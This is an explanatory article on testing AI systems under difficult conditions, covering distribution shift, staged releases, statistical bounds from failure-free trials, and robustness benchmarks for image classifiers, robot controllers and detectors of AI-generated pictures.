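# Testing whether AI systems keep working under difficult conditions

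## What a test can and cannot show about a system in use

Robustness testing checks whether an AI system keeps working when conditions are harsher than its developers expected, or just different. Hospitals, car makers, banks and software companies all do some of it, under various names. It is needed because most modern AI comes from machine learning, in which developers fit a program to a large set of examples instead of writing out the rules it should follow. They can then count how often the program is right on further examples, but that count covers only the examples in the test, and the system may do worse on the ones its users bring.

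The test-deployment gap is the difference between how a system performs in tests and how it performs in production. Production is the engineers' term for the live setting, where real users or patients depend on the system.

Even the strongest current AI models can score lower on hidden test cases than on the cases they used to develop a solution. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave fourteen models 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or forecasting a storm surge. Each model worked as an agent, planning, building and testing a solution by itself over several hours, using cases that came with the task. The researchers then scored the finished work on hidden cases. Some resembled the provided cases, while others differed on purpose, to test whether a solution carried over to new conditions. One task, for instance, asked for a way of analysing vibrations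 that would work on machines the agent had never seen. Scores were 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the provided ones, on a scale of 100, and the models overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points on average.

The provided cases were still worth having. An agent that chose among its eight attempts by its own test scores kept about half of the improvement that a choice by the hidden scores would have brought. So its tests were a usable guide to which solution was better and a poor guide to how good that solution was. (The 18 points need not hold for ordinary engineering work, since Cole and colleagues kept only tasks that leading models found hard.)

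The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same kind of "evaluation gap" for general-purpose AI. Models can reach the right answer on multiple-choice tests by a shortcut, and people use these models in too many ways for anyone to write a test for every failure. Its evidence includes a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers over more than 300,000 real interactions.

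### Model, system and pipeline

Some of the gap between test results and performance in use comes from testing a model alone and then using it as part of a system. A model is a mathematical function whose internal numbers come from training. It takes an input, such as an email, and returns an output, such as the probability that the email is spam. A system is the model together with everything around it that has to work, such as the code that prepares the input, the threshold above which a message goes to the junk folder, the screen, and the person who reads it. In a hospital, the system includes the nurse who gets the model's alert. The pipeline is the chain of steps that collects data, trains a model and serves its outputs to users.

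An accuracy figure usually measures only the model, not the system around it. If the spam filter's training code reads whole messages but the mail server's code cuts them off after 500 characters, the filter will perform worse in service, even with the same model that passed the test. If the "mark as junk" button breaks in one popular mail program, the pipeline will keep collecting labels and next week's model will learn from bad ones, although nobody has changed the model's code. Engineers look for such faults through pipeline validation, which checks the steps and the connections between them as well as the finished model.

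### What a held-out test assumes

Developers usually evaluate a model with a held-out test. They divide their collected examples at random, train the model on one part and test it on the rest. This guards against a model that has only memorised its training examples.

P(x, y) is the probability of meeting an input x together with its correct answer y. Users care about the risk, which is the average error over everything they will ever feed the system. Nobody can measure that directly, so the tester computes the average error over a few thousand held-out examples. If those examples are independent draws from the same P(x, y) that users will meet, the two averages come closer together as the test set grows. Dividing the data at random makes the test set resemble the training set, but it doesn't make either resemble the data users will supply in production.

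*Environment and Distribution Shift*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a start-up its authors encountered that was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. The start-up had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students as the healthy samples. A model could separate the two groups almost perfectly, and a held-out test would have confirmed this because its samples would have come from the same patients and students. But the groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and exercise, and doctors would have needed the test to distinguish patients from healthy older men. The textbook also describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars on pictures from a video-game engine. The detector did very well on test pictures from that engine but failed badly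 in a real car, because every roadside in the game had the same texture and the detector had learned to recognize that texture.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

A difference between the data on which developers built and tested a system and the data it meets in use goes by the name of distribution shift. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, sorts such differences with an identity from probability theory:

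P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y) is how often each answer is the correct one. P(y|x) is the chance that an answer is correct given the input, and P(x|y) is the chance of an input given that the answer is the correct one.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the probability of each label given the input, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, a model trained only on photographs of cats and dogs may start to receive cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat".

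In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. Influenza causes much the same symptoms in January as in July, but far more people in the waiting room have it in January.

Concept shift, also called concept drift, is a change in P(y|x), the probability of a label y given an input x. Dive into Deep Learning illustrates it with the names of soft drinks. "Coke" means one brand in some parts of the United States and any fizzy drink in others, so the correct way to interpret the same order depends on the region.

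Label shift can do harm that doesn't show up in an accuracy figure. Suppose a screening test catches 90% of ill people and clears 90% of healthy ones. If half the people in the test set are ill, nine alarms in ten are right. In a clinic where only 2% are ill, 1,000 patients would include 20 ill people, 18 of whom set off the alarm, and 980 healthy people, 98 of whom also set it off. Fewer than one alarm in six would be right, even though the accuracy is still 90%.

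The three shifts also differ in how easy they are to detect. A team can check for covariate shift without any correct answers by training a second model to tell old inputs from new ones. If that model does no better than chance, the inputs probably have not changed in any way it could detect. This method cannot detect concept shift when P(x) stays the same. In the textbook's extreme case, someone decides overnight to call all cats dogs and all dogs cats, so the pictures are the same as before but every answer is wrong. Only correct answers that people collect after the change would reveal it.

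### An example with rain

Covariate shift is the mildest of the three in theory, and even so it can turn a good test result into a bad forecast. Take an invented camera system that errs on 1% of inputs in clear weather and on 15% of inputs in rain. Its developers collected their pictures in a dry place, and 1% of the test set shows rain. The test gives

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 15% = 1.14% errors.

A customer then installs the system in a town where 20% of the inputs are rainy:

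0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 15% = 3.8% errors.

The error rate has more than tripled, although the model and its accuracy in each kind of weather are unchanged. Only the share of rain has changed, and the developers' single figure did not show how much the error rate depended on it.

The easiest remedy is to publish the two error rates separately, so that customers can combine them according to their local weather. A tester who has only the pictures can get the same result by reweighting, which means multiplying each test example by how common its kind is in use divided by how common it is in the test. Each rainy picture then counts 0.20/0.01 = 20 times, and each clear one about 0.81 times. Reweighting has two weaknesses. First, a test set of 1,000 pictures contains only ten rainy ones, and a system with a 15% error rate in rain will get all ten right about one time in five (0.85^10 ≈ 0.197), so the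 measured rain error rate may be badly off, and reweighting makes that inaccuracy count 20 times as much. Second, reweighting cannot help with snow if the test set has none, because calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero.

A test result is therefore incomplete without the mix of conditions behind it. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) make this point about automated driving in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of places, weather, speeds and other conditions that its developers designed it to handle. The paper treats this domain as part of any claim about the system, so a conclusion about conditions outside it needs new evidence. It applies the same reasoning to records of systems in use. An operator whose cars drive more miles has more chances to crash, so comparing two operators' safety requires dividing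 their crash counts by miles driven in comparable conditions.

### Robust to what, and by how much

Treating robustness as something a system either has or lacks, as people often do, is no use for testing. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) proposes that testers specify what has to stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes it has to survive ("robustness to what"). The paper cites an international technical report on neural networks, adopted by European standards bodies, that describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No finite set of tests could establish that, and no system would pass. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) also treats robustness as relative, not absolute.

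A workable definition is that a system is robust to a stated set of changes, within a stated tolerance, if its performance falls by no more than that tolerance under every change in the set. In the rain example, the verdict depends on both the set of changes and the tolerance. The error rate rises from the developers' 1.14% by 1.26 percentage points when a tenth of the inputs are rainy, and by 2.66 points when a fifth are. With a tolerance of two points, the camera system is robust to 10% rain but not to 20%. With a tolerance of three points, the same camera system is robust to both.

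What counts as performance is also a choice. Tamponi and colleagues compare a filter that picks videos for children with a detector of shoplifters. The filter should block every harmful video, even if it also blocks many innocent ones. A shop may likewise accept false alarms in order to miss few thieves. A change in lighting or vocabulary that made these systems miss more harmful videos or thieves would be serious, but one that caused more false alarms might be tolerable.

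Testers probe robustness with stress tests, where they make conditions harder and watch how performance falls, and with fault injection, where they deliberately make a component fail, such as a database that stops answering. Success against one kind of change does not carry over to another. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) studied programs that learn by acting and receiving rewards. They distinguished five things that can change around such a program, including its starting situation, its view of the world, and how the world responds to its actions. In published benchmarks and in their own small simulated worlds, the ranking of methods depended on which of these had changed, and no method was best in every case. They advise anyone who claims robustness to list the changes tested.

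### From development to production

Software companies have long tested new versions in steps, each closer to actual use. A version passes through four environments, each a separate installation of machines, data and settings. Programmers write and try the code in the development environment, often on their own computers. They then copy it to a standardised testing environment, where testers check that it does what its designers specified. In the acceptance environment, which resembles production and which many engineers call staging, the customer or someone acting for them judges whether the version is fit for release. A version that passes goes to production, where people use it.

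Developers test whether they have built what they set out to build, while an acceptance test checks whether the system meets the needs of the people who will live with it. FINOS's *System Acceptance Testing*, guidance from an open-source software foundation for the finance industry, calls for business owners, users, risk managers and compliance staff to agree on measurable acceptance criteria before testing starts. These are the results the system must reach to be released. If they aren't fixed in advance, a team that has spent a year on a system and then sees a score of 91% will be tempted to decide that 90% was enough. Users then run the test cases themselves, and a named owner signs for the result, including any weaknesses the organisation has chosen to accept. In many companies, operations staff also use this stage to practise switching to a backup machine and restoring lost data, and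 to check that alarms go off and that they can withdraw the new version.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) recommends testing AI agents, which act through other software, by running tasks from start to finish in an environment as close to production as possible. It also recommends checking which files the agent wrote, which database records it changed and which outside services it called, as well as what it reported. An agent that handles loans could give a customer a correct answer but enter the loan in someone else's account.

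Some parts of production are hard to reproduce in an acceptance environment, though. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, warns that test environments are never identical to production and that tests probably do not cover every scenario. Artificial traffic exercises most of the code but few of the states that a long-running service gets into, such as those created by half-full caches and returning visitors. It can also be dangerous, because simulated purchases on a billing system may charge real credit cards. Engineers therefore disable that path in the test, which leaves it untested.

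### Shadow runs, canary releases and A/B tests

The remaining option is to test on live inputs, which engineers can do in several ways that limit the damage from a bad version.

In a shadow run, the new system receives live inputs and someone records its outputs, but nobody acts on them. Google's engineers call this teeing traffic, and hospitals call it a silent trial. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that predicts obstructive hydronephrosis, a blockage that makes an infant's kidney swell. The investigators measured AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The model scored 0.90 in development but 0.50 on new patients in the silent trial. Because nobody acted on its outputs, this failure affected no child's treatment. The investigators found that the children's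 ages had shifted, the proportion of left and right kidneys was different, and the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on medical AI in use, found that methods and terms for silent trials vary, so a buyer who hears that a product passed one still has to ask what the trial involved.

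A shadow run cannot show how people respond to a system's outputs, because nobody acts on those outputs. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender whose model has found that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers default. The pattern would hold in a shadow run. But once the lender used it to make decisions, applicants would find out and all wear Oxfords, and shoes would no longer predict repayment. A shadow run can also make the old and new versions of a system look faster than they are if they share a store of recent results, because each may find answers that the other has just put there.

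A canary release exposes only some users to a new version. Google defines canarying as a partial, time-limited release of a change, together with an evaluation of it. In its example, a faulty version fails on 20% of the requests it handles. Sending it 5% of traffic instead of all traffic reduces the share of all requests that fail because of it from 20% to 1% (0.05 × 20%) while engineers find the fault and withdraw the version. An overall error rate of 1% may look like an ordinary bad day, so the monitoring has to count errors for each version separately. The sample also has to be representative. A canary that runs at three in the morning will miss faults that appear only under heavy load.

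In an A/B test, a company assigns users at random to two versions and compares them on a measure such as how many complete a purchase. Google's engineers describe canarying as effectively a form of A/B testing, since both compare two groups at the same time. *Canary Release*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, distinguishes them by purpose and duration. A canary is meant to catch a broken version within minutes or hours, while an A/B test may need days of data to show which of two working versions does better. Using one release for both purposes can also muddle the results. The difference in duration matters for AI because a drop in the quality of answers may be much harder to spot in an hour than a crash.

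### Why learned systems strain this scheme

The four environments suit a program with a specification, a written account of what it should do. A tester who knows that the tax on 100 euros should be 21 euros can check the program's answer. Testers call a way of determining whether an answer is right an oracle, and learned systems often lack a good one. For example, developers train systems to recognize cats from examples because no one has written down which arrangements of pixels make a cat. Language models' answers are even harder to check. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) points out that they answer in open-ended natural language, where several different replies to one question can be valid, so an exact comparison with an expected answer fails.

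People can label the correct answers by hand, but *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) argues that confidence in a system would often take millions of test inputs, far too many to label, and that labellers may disagree about what is correct. Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, partly solves this problem. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. For example, if someone rewords a film review without altering its meaning, a system that judged it favourable should still do so. One such rule can check any number of inputs without labels. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 of these tests on three language models, using 36 rules, and the models broke the rules in 18% of tests on average. The researchers checked 937 of these violations and found that only about 62% were real faults. In the others, the rewording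 had changed the meaning or both answers were acceptable. The method also misses faults when a system gives the same wrong answer to both versions of an input.

Outputs also vary from one run to the next because most language model systems pick their words partly at random. The same test may pass one day and fail the next when nothing has changed. Huo and colleagues conclude that acceptance criteria should apply to the distribution of outcomes over many runs, not to a single run. FINOS tells banks to set quality thresholds instead of expecting a 100% pass rate. An agent that completes a task nine times in ten will usually pass a single test, but it has only a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so a user who relies on it every day will soon see it fail.

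Testers of ordinary software can measure how thorough their tests are, for example by the share of program lines the tests run. Huo and colleagues find no accepted equivalent for agents. They also cite a survey of open-source agent projects in which only 7 to 8% of tests dealt with qualities such as security, speed and resilience to faults, and most of those were about security. The developers of these projects therefore test behaviour under difficult conditions least.

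In Google's experience, most incidents in its services follow a change to the program or its settings, and a company can hold back each such change until it has passed through the test environments. But a learned system also depends on data, so it can go wrong when nobody has released anything. A shopping site that recommends Santa hats in December may still recommend them in February, when customers no longer want them, even though it is running the same version that passed acceptance testing.

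### How much a clean record proves

Once the acceptance criterion is a rate, somebody has to decide how many trials are enough. Many trials with no failures is the most tempting result and the easiest to misread. Medicine has long dealt with this problem, because drug trials often end without a single case of some feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that "zero events detected" does not show that a treatment is harmless, and that the meaning of such a result depends on how hard the investigators looked, at how many patients, and for how long.

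The bound itself is simple to derive. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* sets this equal to 5% and solves for p, which gives the largest failure rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

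The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For 300 trials without a failure, the exact bound is 0.99% and the shortcut gives 1%. A system that fails on average once in every hundred uses has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without failing. To bring the bound down to one failure in 1,000, a tester needs 3,000 trials without a failure, and for one in a million, three million. This makes it almost impossible to test for rare and severe failures before release. Lin and colleagues note that demonstrating differences in driving safety statistically takes hundreds of millions of miles.

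The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for age groups and sexes in drug trials. If only three of the 300 trials took place in rain and the system didn't fail in any of them, its failure rate in rain could still be as high as 63%. This figure comes from the exact formula, because the shortcut is too crude for numbers that small.

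The assumption that testers most easily violate is that trials are independent. Running ten scenarios thirty times each gives 300 trials, but if failure depends mainly on the scenario, the effective number is closer to ten. Ten independent trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Failures in production can also be linked, as when a power cut in San Francisco stalled many of Waymo's driverless taxis at the same time. A low failure rate per trip gives little warning of such simultaneous failures.

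The bound also applies only to conditions like those of the test. Three hundred trials without a failure in dry weather give no upper bound on how often the system fails in the rain.

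## Image classifiers and robot controllers under altered conditions

Instead of waiting for rain, developers can add it to pictures they already have. Around 2019, researchers began to publish standard test sets made this way, so that different teams could measure distribution shift and compare their results. Most of this work starts from ImageNet, a public collection of photographs that people have sorted into 1,000 classes, such as "toucan" and "pelican". For years, researchers had ranked image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture, by their accuracy on ImageNet's held-out pictures.

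### Damaging known pictures

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took those held-out pictures and damaged them with software. Their test set, ImageNet-C, contains 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- noise, of three kinds (Gaussian, shot and impulse), like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light
- blur, from bad focus, frosted glass, camera motion or zooming
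- weather, meaning snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness
- digital damage, meaning altered contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, which makes 75 damaged versions of every picture. The correct label never changes, so this is covariate shift. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked developers not to train on these corruptions because they wanted to measure how well classifiers handle kinds of damage that were not in their training data.

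To score a classifier on one corruption, a tester adds up its error rates at the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a well-known classifier from 2012:

corruption error = (sum of the classifier's five error rates) / (sum of AlexNet's five error rates)

A classifier's error on each type of corruption is divided by AlexNet's error on the same type, because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 results. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower scores are better.

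As an invented example, suppose a new classifier errs on 40, 48, 56, 64 and 72% of pictures at five increasing levels of fog, and AlexNet errs on 56, 62, 68, 74 and 80%. The sums are 280 and 340, so the new classifier's corruption error for fog is 280/340, or 82%, which means it makes fewer errors in fog than AlexNet. Suppose also that the new classifier errs on 24% of clear pictures and AlexNet on 44%. Over the five levels, fog then adds 280 − 5 × 24 = 160 percentage points to the new classifier's errors and 340 − 5 × 44 = 120 to AlexNet's. The new classifier's relative corruption error is 160/120, or 133%, because fog increases its error rate more than AlexNet's.

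ResNet-50, a network from 2015, made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean pictures. On ImageNet-C, a test set of corrupted pictures, its mean corruption error (mCE), which is measured relative to AlexNet's errors, was 76.7%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that several years of rising accuracy had hardly changed relative robustness, and may have lowered it slightly. Researchers at Google later found that classifiers with equal scores on the ordinary test can perform differently on ImageNet-C.

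A companion set, ImageNet-P, contains short sequences in which a picture tilts or brightens slightly from frame to frame. The tester counts how often the classifier changes its answer. Like metamorphic testing, this requires no labels.

Both sets measure average performance under damage that wasn't designed to fool the classifier. Security researchers more often study adversarial examples, where an attacker computes a small change that makes a particular classifier fail. Good average performance is only weak evidence that a classifier will withstand this worst case.

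### Collecting the same test again

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected a new ImageNet test set of undamaged pictures, following the original procedure, to see whether the published scores would hold. They searched the same photo site, Flickr, for pictures from a similar period, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to pick out the ones that showed each class from grids of 48 candidates. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who picked it was its selection frequency. The researchers also mixed old test pictures into the grids to measure how often workers selected those. They then drew ten new pictures per class with matching frequencies and removed mistakes by hand. The resulting 10,000 pictures form ImageNetV2.

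Every classifier did worse on them, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the ranking hardly changed, and a straight line described the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Chance could not explain the drop, since with 10,000 pictures it moves a score by about one point either way. Another possible explanation was that researchers had spent a decade tuning classifiers to the old test. In that case, each point gained on the old test should have brought less than a point on the new one, because part of the gain would reflect only the old pictures. The slope of 1.11 means that it brought slightly more than a point.

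That left the pictures themselves. Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same pool, differing only in how readily workers had picked the pictures:

| Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the old test |
|---|---|
| 0.73 (ImageNetV2) | −11.8 points |
| 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets had correct labels, and most workers had recognised the pictures in each. Yet how the pictures were chosen changed the average score by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks published after AlexNet.

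To show how the ranking could survive such a drop, Recht and colleagues gave each picture a difficulty and each classifier a skill, s. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, and the chance of a right answer depends on skill minus difficulty, then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ turns a position on the standard bell curve into a probability. A harder test raises μ for every classifier at once. If σ stays the same, they all move down the curve by the same distance and keep their order. This roughly fits the measurements. Accuracies of 82.9% and 56.5% correspond to positions of 0.95 and 0.16. Subtracting 0.34 from both gives accuracies of 73% and 43%, close to the measured 72.2% and 44.0%. Recht and colleagues offered the model as an illustration and did not claim that it was the true cause. It also implies that rankings can change when different classifiers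 find different pictures hard.

Much of the drop in scores came from how the new pictures were matched to the old ones. A selection frequency based on about ten workers is a rough estimate, so some candidates scored well by luck, and matching on such scores can let in pictures that are harder than the old ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the frequencies again and corrected for the resulting bias, which left about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop unexplained. A team that sees scores fall on a rebuilt test set should therefore check the new test before blaming the model.

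### Separating robustness from accuracy

The straight line gave researchers a way to define robustness apart from accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compare one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift with another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on the shifted data, though it lost almost three times as much. They define the effective robustness of a model f as

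ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test, and β is the accuracy that ordinary models with the same acc₁ usually reach on the shifted test. On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted, a classifier that gets 80% on the ordinary test should get 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on the shifted test. Its effective robustness is 2.4 points if it gets 71%, and zero if it gets 68.6%.

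A technique can produce a high ρ without making a classifier more accurate on shifted images. On a test of neighbouring video frames, classifiers given adversarial training, in which the training images are altered to cause mistakes, had an average ρ of 6.7 points. But those that could be compared with the same kind of network without that training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted images that a technique produces, and say both numbers should be positive.

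"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" reports tests of 204 classifiers under 213 conditions, some synthetic (pictures altered by software) and some natural (unaltered pictures from other sources). Many techniques gave high effective robustness, meaning accuracy beyond what a classifier's score on the original test set predicts, to synthetic corruption but little or none to natural shifts. Among nonstandard classifiers, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to ImageNetV2, a natural shift, so one accounted for about 6% of the variation in the other. Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several natural shifts, and it helped little. In the best case, it reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 percentage points to 7.5, and one classifier trained on 300 million pictures showed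 no gain.

### CLIP and training on the web

A much larger gain came the following year with CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from a very large set of pictures and their captions. CLIP can classify "zero-shot", without training on ImageNet's labelled examples, by choosing the class name that best fits the picture. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, tested it on seven natural shifts and reports that zero-shot CLIP models shrank the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. In *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), the models again lie far above the line for ordinary classifiers on five such shifts. However, *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) notes that CLIP lost some accuracy on the ordinary test.

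Researchers disagreed about whether the captions or the pictures in the training data made OpenAI's CLIP models robust. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) compared CLIP-style models with ordinary classifiers trained on the same captioned part of ImageNet. On most shifts, both kinds showed the same relationship between accuracy on the original images and accuracy on the shifted ones, and neither came near the robustness of OpenAI's models. This suggests that the pictures were responsible, at least for datasets of that size.

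If the training data made the difference, CLIP may have been trained on more images like those in the altered tests. ImageNet's ordinary test also differed somewhat from CLIP's training data, and a small accuracy gap between two unfamiliar tests is weaker evidence of robustness than a small gap between a familiar test and an unfamiliar one.

### New distortions for web-trained models

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, raise the same doubt about ImageNet-C. They searched LAION-400M, an open collection of captioned web pictures used for training, and easily found blurred, noisy, foggy and heavily compressed photographs like those in ImageNet-C. Training on such data therefore exposes a classifier to the kinds of distortion used in the test. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) supports this. A standard ResNet-50 trained on real photographs scored 80% on clean pictures and 56%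 under shot noise, while a version trained on computer-generated pictures, which lack such blemishes, fell from 43% to 5%.

Li and colleagues invented six distortions that rarely appear on the web. The distortions rebuild a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, break it into bent vertical lines, or shift strips of it sideways like a digital glitch. Others cover it with geometric shapes, paste stickers over it, or brighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. Each distortion has five levels of severity. The test uses only 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people can take it too.

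Most modern classifiers now do similarly well on ImageNet-C, but their scores on LAION-C vary far more and fall steeply as the distortion grows. One strong classifier scored 99.8% on clean pictures but 45% on mosaics and 25% under stickers. To check that the distorted pictures were still recognisable, the researchers trained this classifier further on 336,000 pictures with the same six distortions. Its scores rose to 81% on mosaics and 67% under stickers, so many of the pictures still contained enough information to be classified. The improvement also shows that the test would quickly lose its value if developers trained on these distortions.

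Li and colleagues also tested 19 students in a dark laboratory, in a total of 11,400 trials. Each student saw a picture for 2.5 seconds, then had two more seconds to click on a class. The researchers compared the best person with the best model on each distortion. The best model did far better on stickers, shapes and checkerboards. The two did about equally well on the other three distortions, though people beat every model on the most severe vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had done much better than models on such tests. The comparison slightly favours the models, because the best model was chosen from 58 and the best person from only 19. People and models also made different mistakes, so a person checking a model's output may catch some errors that a second model would miss.

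### Robots that repeat a movement

A robot controller acts on what it sees, so an altered scene can make it fail in more ways than an image classifier. Many current controllers are vision-language-action models, which take camera pictures and a written instruction and return movements for a robot arm. Developers commonly compare them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The best controllers succeed more than 95% of the time, but the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved very slightly.

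In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested three robot controllers by changing the objects, their positions, the instructions, the tasks and the background. Scores that had been above 90% fell to zero under some of these changes. OpenVLA and π0 failed every time once an object had moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator, and π0.5 reached that point at about 0.4 units. When the researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a tin of soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper on the empty space where the bottle had been.

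A robot arm made nearly the same movement when its instruction was replaced with nonsense such as "xxx". So a controller can pass a test with reworded instructions because it barely uses the instructions. A tester therefore needs some changes that should alter the behaviour as well as some that should not.

LIBERO-PRO's successor, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), covers 17 controllers and 42 kinds of change. In 22 of them, the static shifts, the change is in place before the arm starts. The other 20, the runtime shifts, happen while it is working, and several are fault injections, such as a camera that cuts out. People reviewed simulated runs of every altered task in six rounds to make sure that it was still possible. π0.5 succeeded in 93.3% of unaltered runs, and under the changes it did as follows:

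| What changes | Before the start | Success | During the task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Objects elsewhere, a narrower path | 60.7% | Target moves, obstacle appears | 60.5% |
| Surroundings | Clutter, look-alikes, new colours | 83.9% | Camera moves or cuts out, light changes | 58.1% |
| Observations | Camera at another angle, blur, noise | 43.3% | Frames freeze or arrive late | 86.6% |
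| Timing and commands | Fixed delay or altered control rate | 0.8% | Commands repeat or are out of date | 88.9% |
| Robot | Other starting pose, poor calibration | 85.0% | First grasp fails, object drops | 77.5% |
| Wording | Paraphrased instruction | 93.3% | Instruction restated midway | 94.2% |

The timing tests had the most uneven results. π0.5 succeeded 87.5% of the time despite a brief spike in delay, but almost never when the timing was off throughout. Developers could easily introduce a persistent delay by testing a controller on a fast local computer and then running it over a slower network.

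Averaged over all 17 controllers, static shifts cost 32 points and runtime shifts 26.5. The ranking did not survive as it had on ImageNetV2:

| Controller | Unaltered | Static shifts | Runtime shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.6% | 33.9% | 36.4% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 70.8% | 72.2% |
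| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |

The last five score within 1.4 points of each other on the unaltered tasks, but their scores span 17 points under runtime shifts. A buyer choosing among them by the standard score would learn almost nothing about how they handle disturbances.

Combined changes can do more harm than their separate effects suggest. π0.5 succeeded 70% of the time when the researchers altered how an object fits into its container, and 92.5% when they changed an object's colour. If the two changes caused failures independently, it should have succeeded about 65% of the time with both, but it managed only 12.5%. The other four controllers also scored between 9 and 13%. These similar scores call for some caution, because the test used eight tasks and 12.5% is one in eight, so the combination may have left only one task that any controller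 could do. Some other pairs also did far more harm than either change alone. When the researchers made the arm lose the object and also restated the instruction midway, π0.5 succeeded 17.5% of the time, against 65% and 94% with each change by itself. But it still succeeded 81% of the time when they resized an object and changed the table's texture.

Further training helped with some changes much more than others. The researchers trained π0.5 on 800 demonstrations of altered tasks and 800 of ordinary ones, then tested it on different tasks with the same kinds of change. Its success rate rose from 20% to 96% with an obstacle in the path, but only from 8% to 21% with a displaced camera. The experiments were all in simulation, and the benchmark omits changes in weight and friction, which a real arm would also encounter.

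### Detectors of AI-generated pictures

Software that detects AI-generated pictures has to work on files that websites have resized and compressed. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth, 2026) tested a detector built on CLIP. Its AUC for telling fakes from real photographs fell from 0.996 on clean files to 0.705 under the paper's test, and the share of fakes that passed as real rose from 5.5% to 78%.

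That fall came from a deliberate attack, not from ordinary processing alone. For each fake, the researchers computed a faint pattern designed to fool the detector, confined it to a strip across the top or bottom of the picture, and tuned it to survive simulated resizing, compression and screenshots. This adversarial test shows what a determined forger could do. A single pattern reused on many pictures did less harm, with an AUC of 0.923. The paper's figures clearly show that the attack weakens the detector, but they are inconsistent about how much. A second analysis of the same detector and the same type of attack gives an AUC of 0.938, with 36% of fakes passing as real.

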